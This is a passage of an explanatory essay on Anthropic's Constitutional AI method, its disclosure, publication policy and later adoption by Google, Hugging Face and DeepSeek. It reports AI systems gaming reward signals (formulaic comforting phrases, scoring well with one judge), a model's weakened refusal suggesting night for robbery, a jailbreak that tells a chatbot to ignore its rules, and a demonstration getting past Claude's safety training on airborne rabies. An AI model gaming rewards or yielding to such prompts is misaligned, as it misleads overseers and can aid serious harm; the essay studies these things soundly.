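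The sample answers show the difference in evasiveness. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, the assistant trained on human labels apologises and declines to respond, while the one trained with AI feedback explains that theft harms employees and other customers, then suggests assistance programmes or finding a job. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the first assistant replies that it did not quite understand, while the second recognises a joke but still recommends a diet of fruit, vegetables and lean protein.

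That answer also hints at the method's main failure. With too much reinforcement learning, the assistants became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added the same comforting phrases to almost every reply, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues described this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people or programs aim directly at it; here, the assistants had learned which phrases the preference model scored highly.

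Several remedies seemed to help, though the team judged some of them only by reading samples. They rewrote some principles to discourage answers that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They drew from all 16 principles instead of just one, which made the preference model more robust, and they used soft or clamped labels. These details help anyone repeating the work avoid some of the same failures.

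### What a rival received and what it did not

Anthropic also posted an online repository with the paper. A competing laboratory that read both in December 2022 would have had the following.

| Ingredient | What Anthropic disclosed | What a rival still had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Both stages, the amounts of data, the main settings for the supervised stage and remedies for common failures | Engineers able to run reinforcement learning on a large model |
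| Principles | All 32, word for word | Nothing |
| Instructions for the critic and the judge | The worked examples for critiques, revisions and step-by-step comparisons | Nothing |
| Red-team prompts | The 42,496 human-written ones, which Anthropic had shared with an earlier paper | A model to write more of them |
| Tests | The multiple-choice questions and samples of the assistants' answers | People to compare finished assistants |
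| Models | Their size and the general way Anthropic trained them | A strong pretrained model and a helpful-only version of it |
| Pretraining | A reference to earlier work and a remark that the models had since improved | The data, the computing power and whatever produced the improvement |
| Software | The names of the people who built it | Systems for training across many machines, for reinforcement learning and for producing answers quickly |

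The paper describes what some important software did but does not supply it. Bai and colleagues credit Saurav Kadavath with a system for prompting, generating answers and evaluation, which they call one of the project's primary tools. They say Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the core reinforcement learning system, in work led by Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei. Anthropic also did not release the weights of any of the models.

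A rival could fill part of the gap by using the helpfulness comparisons Anthropic had released in April to make a helpful-only model. OpenAI and Google hardly needed them, since they had their own models, staff and data.

The principles themselves were probably the least valuable part of the disclosure. Bai and colleagues chose them in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and found that using more of them did not improve the harmlessness scores of the revisions. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, reported that the largest dialogue models could learn to be harmless from a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, which any competitor could have written. The more useful finding was that a language model could judge harm well enough to replace tens of thousands of human labels, and Anthropic could not take that knowledge back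 once the paper was out.

### Whether Anthropic trained early Claude this way

Bai and colleagues describe a series of research models and never mention Claude, so a reader in December 2022 would not have learned from the paper that Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot. The paper's 52-billion-parameter assistant was not Claude. Anthropic told its testers that Claude was a new, larger model with an architecture similar to the one in the published research. Scale AI, which supplies data and software to AI developers, had early access to Claude and compared it with ChatGPT in January 2023.

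It is harder to establish whether Anthropic used Constitutional AI to train the first Claude. The clearest evidence is a January 2026 post, *Claude's new constitution*, in which Anthropic wrote that it "first began training Claude models using Constitutional AI" in 2023. If that date is right, the Claude that Anthropic trained in 2022 and withheld was not originally trained with the method. The obvious alternative is ordinary RLHF, since Anthropic had published its own version in April 2022, but Anthropic does not name the earlier technique in the post.

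Scale AI's comparison suggests otherwise, because its testers already described Claude as a product of Constitutional AI on 17 January 2023. They relied partly on the December paper and partly on what Claude told them about itself, and neither is good evidence of how Anthropic trained that version. A chatbot can describe its own training only if its developer has put the information into its training data or instructions, and the description may be wrong or out of date. But the testers had also talked to Anthropic and may have heard about the method directly. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic retrained Claude with the new method in the first weeks of January, or if it gave only a rough date for the change three years later.

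Outsiders were using Claude by this time. TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations* described a closed test in which selected people used it through Slack. *Introducing Claude*, Anthropic's March 2023 announcement of the public release, said that partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been testing it for the past few months. The announcement describes Claude as a product of Anthropic's research on helpful, honest and harmless systems but does not name Constitutional AI.

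Anthropic soon made the connection explicit. *Claude's Constitution* (2023), posted on 9 May, calls the released Claude an assistant "trained with Constitutional AI" and prints its principles in full. Anthropic had issued a short policy memo in April to accompany the paper by Bai and colleagues, and explained in a footnote that the research principles were not the ones it used for Claude.

The two sets overlap considerably, however. The May list has 58 principles, some of which draw on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service or rules that DeepMind had written for its own chatbot. One group of 16 comes almost entirely from the comparison principles in the December paper, with light editing. For instance, "a peaceful, ethical, and respectful person" replaces King and Gandhi. Readers of the paper had therefore seen early versions of more than a quarter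 of the principles that Anthropic later published for Claude, but not the 15 that discourage an AI from seeking power, preserving itself or putting its own interests before humanity's.

Anthropic most likely trained Claude in 2022 by other means, developed Constitutional AI on separate research models, published the method in December, and applied it to Claude around the turn of the year or soon after. If so, the paper revealed a technique that Anthropic was about to use in its first product, but not how it had made the chatbot it was withholding.

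### The reasons and warnings in the paper

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing the method, the first of which was to "scale supervision", meaning to let people provide a small amount of careful oversight and have AI systems extend it. They expected this to matter more as AI systems came to match or exceed people at more tasks, because people would struggle to judge the work. But they thought it would succeed only if the supervising model's abilities kept pace with those of the model it supervised and if the supervisor kept to its intended goals. They conceded that handing more decisions to machines could make those decisions harder to understand.

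Another reason was to fix the evasiveness of Anthropic's April assistant. This would make the assistant more useful, and it would also help research. Anthropic hoped to have models automatically attack other models to find weaknesses, which would be pointless if an assistant could withstand the attacks only by being trained to refuse everything.

They also wanted to make the aims of training easier to see. Even when a company publishes tens of thousands of human labels, nobody can read them and work out what they teach a model to do. Sixteen sentences are much easier to inspect. Reading them tells people what the developer was aiming for, though not exactly how the assistant will behave, because a model still has to interpret terms such as "ethical" and "harmful".

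The last reason was that editing principles takes less time than collecting new human labels. Bai and colleagues thought that the same approach could change an assistant's writing style, tone or personality, and that faster experiments would help researchers study how training one trait affects others.

All four are reasons to develop the method, but Bai and colleagues never explain why Anthropic published it or discuss what competitors might gain. Their concern with transparency comes closest to a reason for publishing, because principles can inform the public only if the public can read them. They also thought that a wider group of people should eventually rework the principles, which outsiders could hardly do without knowing how the method uses them. Anthropic was more direct in its April 2023 memo on the method. Among the highlights for policymakers, it listed that Constitutional AI improves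 performance and lowers the cost of alignment, which "incentivizes developers to adopt this method". Anthropic was therefore presenting adoption by other companies as a benefit by April, but the memo is weaker evidence of what the company thought when the paper came out four months earlier.

In a short section on broader impacts, Bai and colleagues warn that the method has a dual use, because it makes it easier to train a model to behave as its creator intends, and some creators have bad intentions. They single out the supervised stage as particularly accessible because it does not require an efficient reinforcement learning system, which is one of the hardest things for a small group to build.

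Someone who only wants a chatbot that helps with crimes gains little from this. The helpful-only model already does that, as the wifi example shows, so they could stop before the first critique. The danger is greater when someone wants a character that following instructions alone does not produce, such as an assistant that consistently favours one political party or slips advertising into friendly advice. RLHF would require them to find, instruct and pay workers to reward that behaviour, whereas Constitutional AI might require only a few sentences and a capable model. Bai and colleagues do not examine such cases, but their remarks about changing a model's tone and personality show how general the method is.

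They also warn that honest developers who replace human labelers with a feedback model may release an assistant with flaws that no human has seen. People who label thousands of answers see how the model behaves, and some will notice problems that nobody was looking for. Bai and colleagues weigh this risk against the benefit of sparing workers the unpleasant job of coaxing models into saying vile things. In the April memo, Anthropic added that the method was no substitute for robust testing before deployment.

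## The March 2023 statement: which research Anthropic publishes and why

On 8 March 2023, twelve weeks after the Constitutional AI paper came out, Anthropic released *Core views on AI safety*, which includes an explanation of what research the company publishes. Anthropic wrote that its motto until then had been "show, don't tell", and that it had put out a steady stream of safety research without saying much about its strategy. It decided to say more because the wider public had begun to notice how fast AI was advancing. The explanation is the closest thing to an official account of why the company published Constitutional AI. Because Anthropic wrote it after the paper came out, it is better evidence of how the company justified such choices in March than of what it was thinking in December.

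### Three kinds of research

Anthropic sorts its research projects into three categories by purpose. Two of the categories concern alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions.

| Category | Purpose | Anthropic's examples | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI systems better at any sort of task | Making language models more efficient, improving reinforcement learning algorithms | Generally unpublished |
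| Alignment capabilities | Develop new algorithms for training systems to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable | RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate, reducing bias, automated red-teaming | None stated |
| Alignment science | Find out whether systems are really aligned, how well the training techniques work and whether they will still work on more capable systems | Mechanistic interpretability, red-teaming, using language models to test language models | None stated |

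In debate, AI models argue with each other to help a person judge which answer is right. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what computations a neural network performs.

Anthropic compared the two kinds of alignment research to the blue and red teams in a security exercise. Researchers in alignment capabilities, the blue team, invent ways to train models, and researchers in alignment science, the red team, try to show where those methods fail. Anthropic placed some of its work on honesty on the border between the two, and red-teaming can belong to either, depending on whether the aim is to train a model or to examine it. Capabilities research supports both kinds by producing and improving the models that alignment researchers study.

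Anthropic said it "generally" keeps capabilities research private because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The statement doesn't promise to publish all other research, and nothing in it required the company to publish Constitutional AI. Readers could easily assume such a promise, since Anthropic had already published its work on RLHF and Constitutional AI and described its safety research as valuable to the whole AI community.

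### Why share a training technique

Anthropic never listed its reasons for publishing safety techniques. It came closest when it described what it would do in three scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If the problem is moderately hard, Anthropic wrote, its main contribution will be to identify the risks and "to find and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems". Propagating a method means getting other developers to use it. A laboratory worried about catastrophe has good reason to want that, because training its own model safely does not protect anyone from a competitor's dangerous model.

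The case for sharing Constitutional AI is weaker if making AI safe proves either very easy or very hard. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does. Sharing the method would still help other companies reduce toxic output and misuse. Anthropic expected its alignment work to bring the benefits of advanced AI sooner in this scenario, so some acceleration of AI development would be welcome.

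In the pessimistic future, no technique can control a system much more capable than people are. Anthropic would then want to gather evidence of the danger and persuade the world to stop. A method that makes chatbots polite and cheap to train would do little good, and it could do harm by making dangerous systems look safe and sell more easily. Anthropic warned that this future might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that developers should assume they may be in it until they have sufficient evidence otherwise. Strictly applied, that advice is a reason to be cautious about spreading Constitutional AI, but Anthropic did not apply it to publishing. An employee later wrote in a forum discussion that Anthropic had no official odds for the three futures, but that opinions within the company averaged out to a roughly even spread.

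Anthropic gave three more reasons while defending RLHF against the criticism that a technique so economically valuable was not "really" safety research. They are reasons for doing such research, and some support publishing it more strongly than others.

One reason to publish is that later techniques build on useful earlier ones. Anthropic wrote that Constitutional AI, automated red-teaming and debate would not have been possible without earlier work on RLHF. Constitutional AI is a clear case, because it reuses most of the RLHF procedure. This history supports publication fairly well, since OpenAI researchers did and published much of the early work on RLHF, and Anthropic built on it. However, some of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and would have known a good deal about the technique anyway. Companies can also use published techniques to build better products.

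Anthropic also argued that alignment capabilities research makes models more honest and more corrigible (willing to accept correction), which lets them help with alignment research. This is a stronger reason to develop the techniques than to publish them, since Anthropic could use such models in its own laboratory without disclosing how it trained them. Publication extends the benefit to researchers who work with other companies' models, but those companies can also use the improved models for capabilities research.

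The remaining reason depends much more on publication. Anthropic suggested that developers may invest more in making their models safe and in detecting failures if they see that alignment research makes models more valuable to people. They could not see this if the technique were kept secret. In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes from April 2023, Andy Matuschak complained that the company never explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its published safety work. He also objected that it said nothing about the incentives of its own founders, funders and employees, who he thought would all face strong pressure to speed up.

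Anthropic had partly answered the complaint about other laboratories by arguing that they will adopt safety techniques that make their products better. But the statement doesn't explain why a competitor would adopt a method that made its chatbot safer but slower or more expensive. The argument also implies that the benefit and the drawback of publishing grow together, because rivals are more likely to adopt a technique with more commercial value, and such a technique also gives them more help in building and selling powerful systems.

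Anthropic could also have described the method privately to the few laboratories training large models instead of publishing it. A critic of the company later suggested this for some of its safety research, arguing that private sharing could achieve most of the benefit with little downside except the loss of a commercial advantage. For Constitutional AI, private sharing would have kept the details from newer competitors, but also from academics who might have found flaws and members of the public who wanted to know how a company shapes its chatbot's behaviour.

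### What Anthropic told policymakers

In April 2023 Anthropic explained the method to policymakers in a two-page memo on the paper by Bai and colleagues. It described RLHF as the industry standard for matching models to human preferences and wrote that Constitutional AI "improves upon and partly replaces" it. The main benefits it listed, all repeated from the paper, were greater harmlessness with minimal impact on helpfulness, aims that outsiders can read, and less human labelling.

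In the memo, Anthropic also suggested that drafting a constitution could be a democratic process, with different groups helping to fit a system to the preferences of an organisation, community or culture. It thought Constitutional AI might help models resist attempts to provoke bad behaviour, because helpfulness and harmlessness would conflict less.

Anthropic said in March that showing developers the commercial value of alignment research might encourage them to invest in safety. Its April memo applies the same idea to Constitutional AI, with better performance and lower costs as the incentive. Anthropic warned in the memo that Constitutional AI could make it easier to train "pernicious systems", but did not tell policymakers that cheaper training might also help its competitors release more powerful products sooner.

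The memo is also more promotional than the paper. Anthropic told policymakers that the method lets people peek into the "black box" by making a model's objectives and reasoning explicit. The principles make the developer's objectives explicit, but the paper reported that the model's written critiques were often inaccurate, so they are a poor guide to its reasoning. Anthropic also described the method, under a graph, as both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF, but in its own list of benefits it claimed only a minimal impact on helpfulness.

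Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, described its work in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the March statement. The team briefed officials on how AI systems change as they grow. It also worked with NIST, the American standards agency, because it thought existing ways of measuring AI safety were poor. It spent much of its time answering policymakers' questions, which had increased sharply since ChatGPT launched. Clark wrote that the team aimed to give impartial advice, including information unflattering to Anthropic, partly because it expected officials to trust laboratories that had helped them early on.

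Clark had also demonstrated Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of American lawmakers. He recalled getting around the model's safety training and getting it to cooperate when he asked how to make rabies airborne. Anthropic had written that it tried to be thoughtful about showing frontier capabilities. This demonstration suggests that it was willing to show them to officials to expose the model's weaknesses.

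### What Anthropic conceded

In the statement, Anthropic acknowledged the drawbacks of this kind of research. It wrote that alignment capabilities techniques are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". They don't have to be, because a new algorithm might be inefficient or become useful only once models are more capable. Constitutional AI, however, worked on the models of 2022, and Anthropic advertised its low cost.

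Anthropic also wrote that it must "make every effort" to avoid safety-motivated research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It said it did not believe the systems of the time posed an imminent concern, so helping a competitor improve a chatbot in 2023 would not by itself break this commitment. It would if the same help led to dangerous systems arriving earlier, which is hard to rule out for Constitutional AI because Anthropic designed it to keep working as models become more capable.

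In a passage about how quickly AI might advance, Anthropic warned of feedback loops in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. It thought this process had already begun. Its examples were code-writing models, which were making AI researchers more productive, and Constitutional AI, which was "reducing our dependence on human feedback".

The loop in the second example depends on the feedback model. A laboratory with a more capable model can use it as the judge and get better judgements for training the next assistant. The paper offered some support for this, since larger models judged harmfulness more accurately. Each cycle also needs fewer people, so it can run faster. In 2022 this loop was narrow, because the feedback model judged only harmlessness.

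Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries rather than years or decades, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen. So it had published Constitutional AI, even though it counted the method among the early signs of that transition.

### Is Constitutional AI capabilities research?

Anthropic classified Constitutional AI as alignment capabilities research. But its definition of capabilities research includes work that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning algorithms, and Constitutional AI makes training cheaper and uses reinforcement learning. If it counts as capabilities research, Anthropic broke its general rule against publishing such work.

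The literal wording favours Anthropic. Constitutional AI keeps the same reinforcement learning algorithm but changes where the judgements behind the score come from. RLHF does the same, and Anthropic puts the two methods in the same category. Constitutional AI also doesn't make language models more efficient in the usual sense, because the finished assistant needs as much computing power as before. The method saves human labour, but training takes more computing power because models have to write the revisions and make the comparisons.

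The results also favour Anthropic. Hendrycks and Mazeika would ask whether a technique improved safety without improving general ability. The assistants trained with Constitutional AI became more harmless and slightly less helpful than those trained with human feedback, which is roughly what one would hope to see from safety research. Human labelling was also not a large obstacle for a wealthy competitor, since OpenAI had managed with about 40 contractors.

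Anthropic's account of AI progress also supports its case. It thought computation was probably the most important ingredient, and expected the amount used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. If computation drives progress, cheaper harmlessness labels would make little difference to when dangerous systems arrive.

The first argument against Anthropic is that its definitions of capabilities and alignment capabilities overlap. Alignment capabilities include algorithms that make systems more helpful, and a more helpful assistant usually does more tasks well, so a researcher could often put the same improvement in either category. Anthropic also named data and algorithms, along with computation, as the main ingredients of progress, and Constitutional AI is an algorithm for producing training data.

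The general idea also applies well beyond harmlessness. A laboratory can write principles about clear explanations, correct reasoning or good code, and have a model judge answers by those instead. Whether this works depends on how well the model can judge the task. Bai and colleagues expected a later version to do without human labels for helpfulness as well. That version would replace the human part of ordinary product training, and it would be very hard to distinguish from research into making models generally better.

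A deeper problem is that Anthropic sorts research by purpose but withholds capabilities research because of its effects. A competitor gains the same thing from a paper whatever the research was for. If a safety technique speeds up progress as much as a piece of capabilities research would, the same reason for secrecy applies, but Anthropic's rule covers only the capabilities research. This worry is more than theoretical, because Anthropic, in its remark about feedback loops, cites Constitutional AI alongside code-writing models as an example of AI speeding up AI research.

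On balance, Anthropic's label is reasonable for the method it published in December 2022, because the experiments were about harmlessness and the saving in human labour was probably small beside the other costs of building a large model. The label is less convincing for the broader discovery that a model's judgements can replace people's in training. Readers of the paper learned both at once, so Anthropic could not decide whether to publish from the three categories alone and had to weigh the likely effects.

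### A reader's objection and Anthropic's reply

Soon after the statement appeared, Gabe M, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked Anthropic how it should decide what to publish (*All of Gabe M's Comments + Replies*). Gabe M had understood the policy as keeping capabilities research private and publishing the rest, and found that "slightly dissonant" with the decision to hold Claude back.

According to the objection, much of what made Claude both safe and capable probably came from RLHF or its version with AI feedback. By keeping Claude from the public for fear of bad effects on the wider world, Anthropic had therefore in effect withheld some alignment capabilities research for the same reason it gave for withholding capabilities research. Gabe M thought the fear was justified and concluded that Anthropic should extend its caution to other alignment capabilities work, especially techniques like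 RLHF that might do more to advance AI in general.

This objection does not describe what Anthropic did quite accurately. The company withheld a model, but it published its RLHF method in the same spring in which, by its own account, it trained the first Claude. Releasing a finished chatbot also has different effects from publishing a paper, which mainly helps specialists who already have a large model. Still, the objection identifies a real difficulty. If Claude's abilities were worrying enough to keep it private, Anthropic needed some reason to think it was safe to tell competitors how to produce part of those abilities. For RLHF, it could have pointed out that OpenAI had published a similar method a month earlier, but it could not make that argument for Constitutional AI in December.

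Gabe M thought the problem might extend to alignment science. Researchers at Stanford University had recently published Hyena, a language model design intended to rival the transformer, on which most current models are based, and to handle much longer texts with far less computation. This was plainly capabilities research, but the Hyena paper cited several of Anthropic's interpretability results as motivation and said the work would not have been possible without progress in that field. The acknowledgement shows that capabilities researchers can use work whose only aim was to understand models, though it doesn't show how much Anthropic's papers contributed. Gabe M suggested that Anthropic should perhaps keep more of its interpretability research private.

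Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that he thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe to publish. He said that no area of research was "blanket safe to publish" and that Anthropic weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of advancing capabilities. Difficult cases went to a formal infohazard review, an internal check on whether publishing the information would do more harm than good.

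Given this reply, the three categories in the March statement should be read as a guide to what Anthropic is likely to do, while the decision about a particular paper depends on comparing its benefits and risks. That comparison is a better test than the categories alone because it is based on the effects of publishing. Calling Constitutional AI alignment research was therefore not enough to justify publishing it, and someone at Anthropic should have judged that the benefit to safety outweighed any help it gave competitors.

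Olah did not say whether that happened. He described the procedure in 2023 without mentioning the December paper, so the review may not have existed when Anthropic published that paper, or the company may have considered the case too easy to need one. He also did not explain who carried out the reviews, how they estimated acceleration, or how much weight they gave to misuse, which Anthropic had identified as a danger of Constitutional AI in both the paper and the memo. His reticence is understandable, because competitors could learn where to look from a list of subjects too risky to publish. Gabe M accepted the answer. Someone later asked which organisations had public policies on such information, and Gabe M remarked that Anthropic's did not seem very public compared with parts of the policy at Conjecture, another AI company.

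Because so little of the procedure is public, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic withholds a paper to protect the world or to protect its business. Capabilities research is usually valuable to competitors, so either motive would lead the company to keep it secret. Another participant in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* noticed that judging which results are safe to publish seems to require knowledge gained from working on frontier models, so the people best placed to judge work at Anthropic. The participant found this "kind of dangerous" and thought independent oversight might help.

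Olah's written reply makes a favourable balance of benefit and risk necessary for publication but, as a critic later pointed out, does not commit Anthropic to publishing everything that passes this test. The critic searched for a commitment to share safety research and found only a general line on Anthropic's research page about sharing what it learns, and some remarks in interviews. Daniela Amodei had said on one podcast that the company publishes its safety research, and Olah had said on another that it planned to share this work and did not want to hoard it. Someone else in that discussion had heard that papers were missing because Anthropic had too few people with enough knowledge and discretion to check borderline cases, so research that was probably harmless could go unpublished for lack of time to approve it.

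## What other developers did with the method

The case for publishing Constitutional AI was that other developers would use it to train safer models, and the case against was that they would use it to train more capable ones. Both predictions came true to some extent. Google used a version of the method in the safety training of its Gemini models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used one to improve its model's answers in general. It is harder to tell how much either company gained, because companies that put the method into products rarely measured its effect.

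### Google's test of AI labels against human ones

The most careful outside test came about nine months after Anthropic's paper. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) pointed out that Anthropic had not directly compared AI feedback with human feedback. To make that comparison, they trained small versions of PaLM 2, Google's main family of language models at the time, on either human labels or labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation and giving harmless ones. For the conversation tasks, the team used the human comparisons that Anthropic had released with its April 2022 paper.

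The large model produced soft labels much as Anthropic's feedback model did. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the list, so the team asked every question twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and averaged the results. They either simply asked the model which answer was better or gave it instructions resembling the guidance that companies give human raters. Neither kind of prompt used a constitution.

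| Task | What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | How often they preferred it to the model before reinforcement learning | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | How often they preferred it to the model before reinforcement learning | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Share of answers they rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Before reinforcement learning, people had rated 64 per cent of the model's answers harmless, so AI labels improved harmlessness twice as much as human labels did. This supports the prediction about safer models, although Anthropic's old harmlessness labels were noisy and better human labels might have done as well.

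The other two tasks support the prediction about capability. As Bai and colleagues had expected, AI labels could replace human ones for helpfulness too. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues dispensed with the preference model and had a language model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They used its probabilities for the ten numbers to calculate an average:

score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

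A judge that assigns equal probability to 7 and 8 gives a score of 7.5. In the helpfulness experiment, the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, and people still preferred the trained model to the original 66 per cent of the time. This is a small working example of the feedback loop Anthropic described in March 2023, in which AI helps improve AI.

Lee and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's warning about misuse. They thought the best protection was controlling access to powerful models, especially to their inner workings, and did not suggest keeping training methods secret.

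### Google's use of it in Gemini

Google soon adapted the method for a product. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes a way of producing safety training data "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI". Google's staff listed about 20 types of harm and collected requests likely to provoke them. They then gave a language model "constitutions", which were passages adapted from Google's content policies, and had it revise answers and choose between candidates. For a question about an election, for example, the instructions encouraged it not to take sides.

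Google adopted the method for harmlessness, as Anthropic had hoped a competitor would. Google also found that reasoning from its policies helped it respond to new kinds of harmful request without collecting examples of each, which resembles the time saving Anthropic had hoped for. But Google combined the AI-revised answers with answers written by people, and still collected human preferences about safety for reinforcement learning. It reported that its models broke its content policies less often over time, but it did not report how much of the improvement came from the constitutional data.

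Google was also slow to replace its human raters. According to *Gemma* (2024), a report on its smaller open models, the reward still came from human comparisons. Google used a stronger model as an automatic rater only to help choose training settings and to detect when the assistant was exploiting flaws in the reward. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google was combining a reward model based on human preferences with a second model that graded answers against written criteria.

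### Open models

Small groups had a further obstacle, because reinforcement learning on a large model is difficult to run. Researchers at Stanford University largely removed it in May 2023 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model. It uses the same formula as a preference model to turn a difference Δ into a probability, but calculates Δ from the assistant itself:

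Δ = β · [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))]

Here π is the probability the assistant gives an answer during training, π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before training, and β sets how much a change in probability counts. Training raises Δ by increasing the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one.

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used DPO and AI feedback to build a chatbot of the same name. The researchers started with an open 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. They used an existing collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models and scores from OpenAI's GPT-4 for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, they paired the best-scoring answer with one of the others, chosen at random. The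 training took a few hours on 16 graphics processors and needed no human labels.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, which was ten times larger and trained on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. Llama 2 was slightly ahead on another test. GPT-4 judged both tests and had also produced the scores used to train Zephyr, so the results may overstate Zephyr's quality. Zephyr was also much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and programming. Still, a small team had used AI feedback to produce a competitive chatbot. Tunstall and colleagues trained it only to be helpful and wrote that they had not considered whether it produced harmful output.

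Four months later, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used Anthropic's method for its original purpose, applying both stages to another Mistral-based model with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. The team copied principles from Anthropic's repository and used about 42,600 of its red-team prompts, but wrote their own worked examples because Anthropic's did not suit the smaller model.

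On ten harmful requests, the resulting model avoided undesirable content every time, while a model trained without the constitutional data avoided it five times. When the team added a well-known prompt that tells a chatbot to ignore its rules, the scores fell to five and one out of ten, respectively. The team found no clear loss of helpfulness. Ten prompts are far too few to measure how safe a model is, but the project showed that outsiders could repeat the procedure with Anthropic's published materials.

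The team also rewrote two principles so that the model would reject bad requests with humour or sarcasm, in the style of xAI's chatbot Grok. One question in the new training data was whether to rob a convenience store in the morning or at night. The model mocked the question, recommended night because fewer people would be around, and suggested finding a legal way to get the money. Changing the chatbot's personality was as easy as Bai and colleagues had expected, but the change weakened the refusal in this case.

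### DeepSeek's use for general performance

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a competitor using the method to improve its product. Two years after Anthropic's paper, it wrote in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had used "the constitutional AI approach" for questions whose answers a program cannot check. In mathematics and some programming, a program can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek had V3 evaluate answers several times and used the votes as feedback to train V3 itself. It could add written principles to steer the result.

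DeepSeek reported better alignment but said the main benefit was a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, which depend on judgement. It called combining a language model with extra written information "of paramount importance" and expected this to help models improve themselves, which is quite different from teaching a chatbot to refuse criminal requests.

DeepSeek gave no figure for how much the approach improved V3, but it did measure V3 as a judge on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. V3 averaged 87.0 per cent alone and 89.6 per cent when it voted six times, while the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested averaged 88.7 per cent. Voting helped most with reasoning, where V3's score rose from 84.3 to 89.2 per cent. V3 also slightly outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, but DeepSeek had changed many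 other things, so that result cannot show that Anthropic's method helped a rival catch up.

### From principles to rubrics

By 2025, many researchers were training models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade answers. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets, so an answer that meets six of eight earns 0.75. Like Constitutional AI, training with rubrics uses written standards and an AI judge. But the criteria are usually specific to the question, and the judge can grade a single answer without comparing it with another.

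Safety is a small part of this work. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. The essential criteria cover safety and critical facts, while the rest cover matters such as reasoning, completeness and style.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports that such training can be cheap. One experiment used 402 prompts that tested how well a model follows complicated instructions. Each prompt had four to nine expert-written criteria, about seven on average. The AI judge cost about $12 for the whole run. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and answers became a third shorter. The team then generated new answers and graded them with a different judge, but the result was inconclusive, so the model may partly have learned to score well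 with the particular judge used in training.

Another group let a model write the criteria for judging its own reasoning. According to *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the model's reasoning improved steadily even when these criteria were the only source of reward. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, the reasoning did not improve and at one point suddenly got worse, so the criteria must have contained useful information. This is capabilities research by Anthropic's definition, and it relies on the same broad discovery that a model's judgements can guide training.

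### Limits in smaller models

Anthropic's experiments had suggested that small models would be poor judges, and later work mostly supported this. Lee and colleagues compared AI labels for summaries with human ones. Their largest model's labels matched the human labels 78.0 per cent of the time, a smaller model's 73.8 per cent and the smallest model's 62.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

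Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, using Anthropic's prompts and principles. Llama criticised and revised its own answers, while OpenAI's larger GPT-4o chose between finished ones. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 per cent. However, the model's average score on MT-Bench also fell by 9.8 per cent, mostly because of the second turn of the conversations. The model also began to end answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers it had learned to imitate.

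Hugging Face had avoided both problems with a model of similar size. It mixed in a large set of ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness and supplied worked examples to prevent badly formatted revisions. These steps may explain the difference. A small developer that cleans its data can probably use the method, but the published procedure was not enough by itself.

How well the method works also depends on the model. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to criticise and revise their answers to 90 harmful requests. They first disabled the models' tendency to refuse. The two models based on Llama produced revisions that were far less harmful than their original answers. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 often failed to notice anything wrong, and some critiques suggested ways to improve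 a harmful answer.

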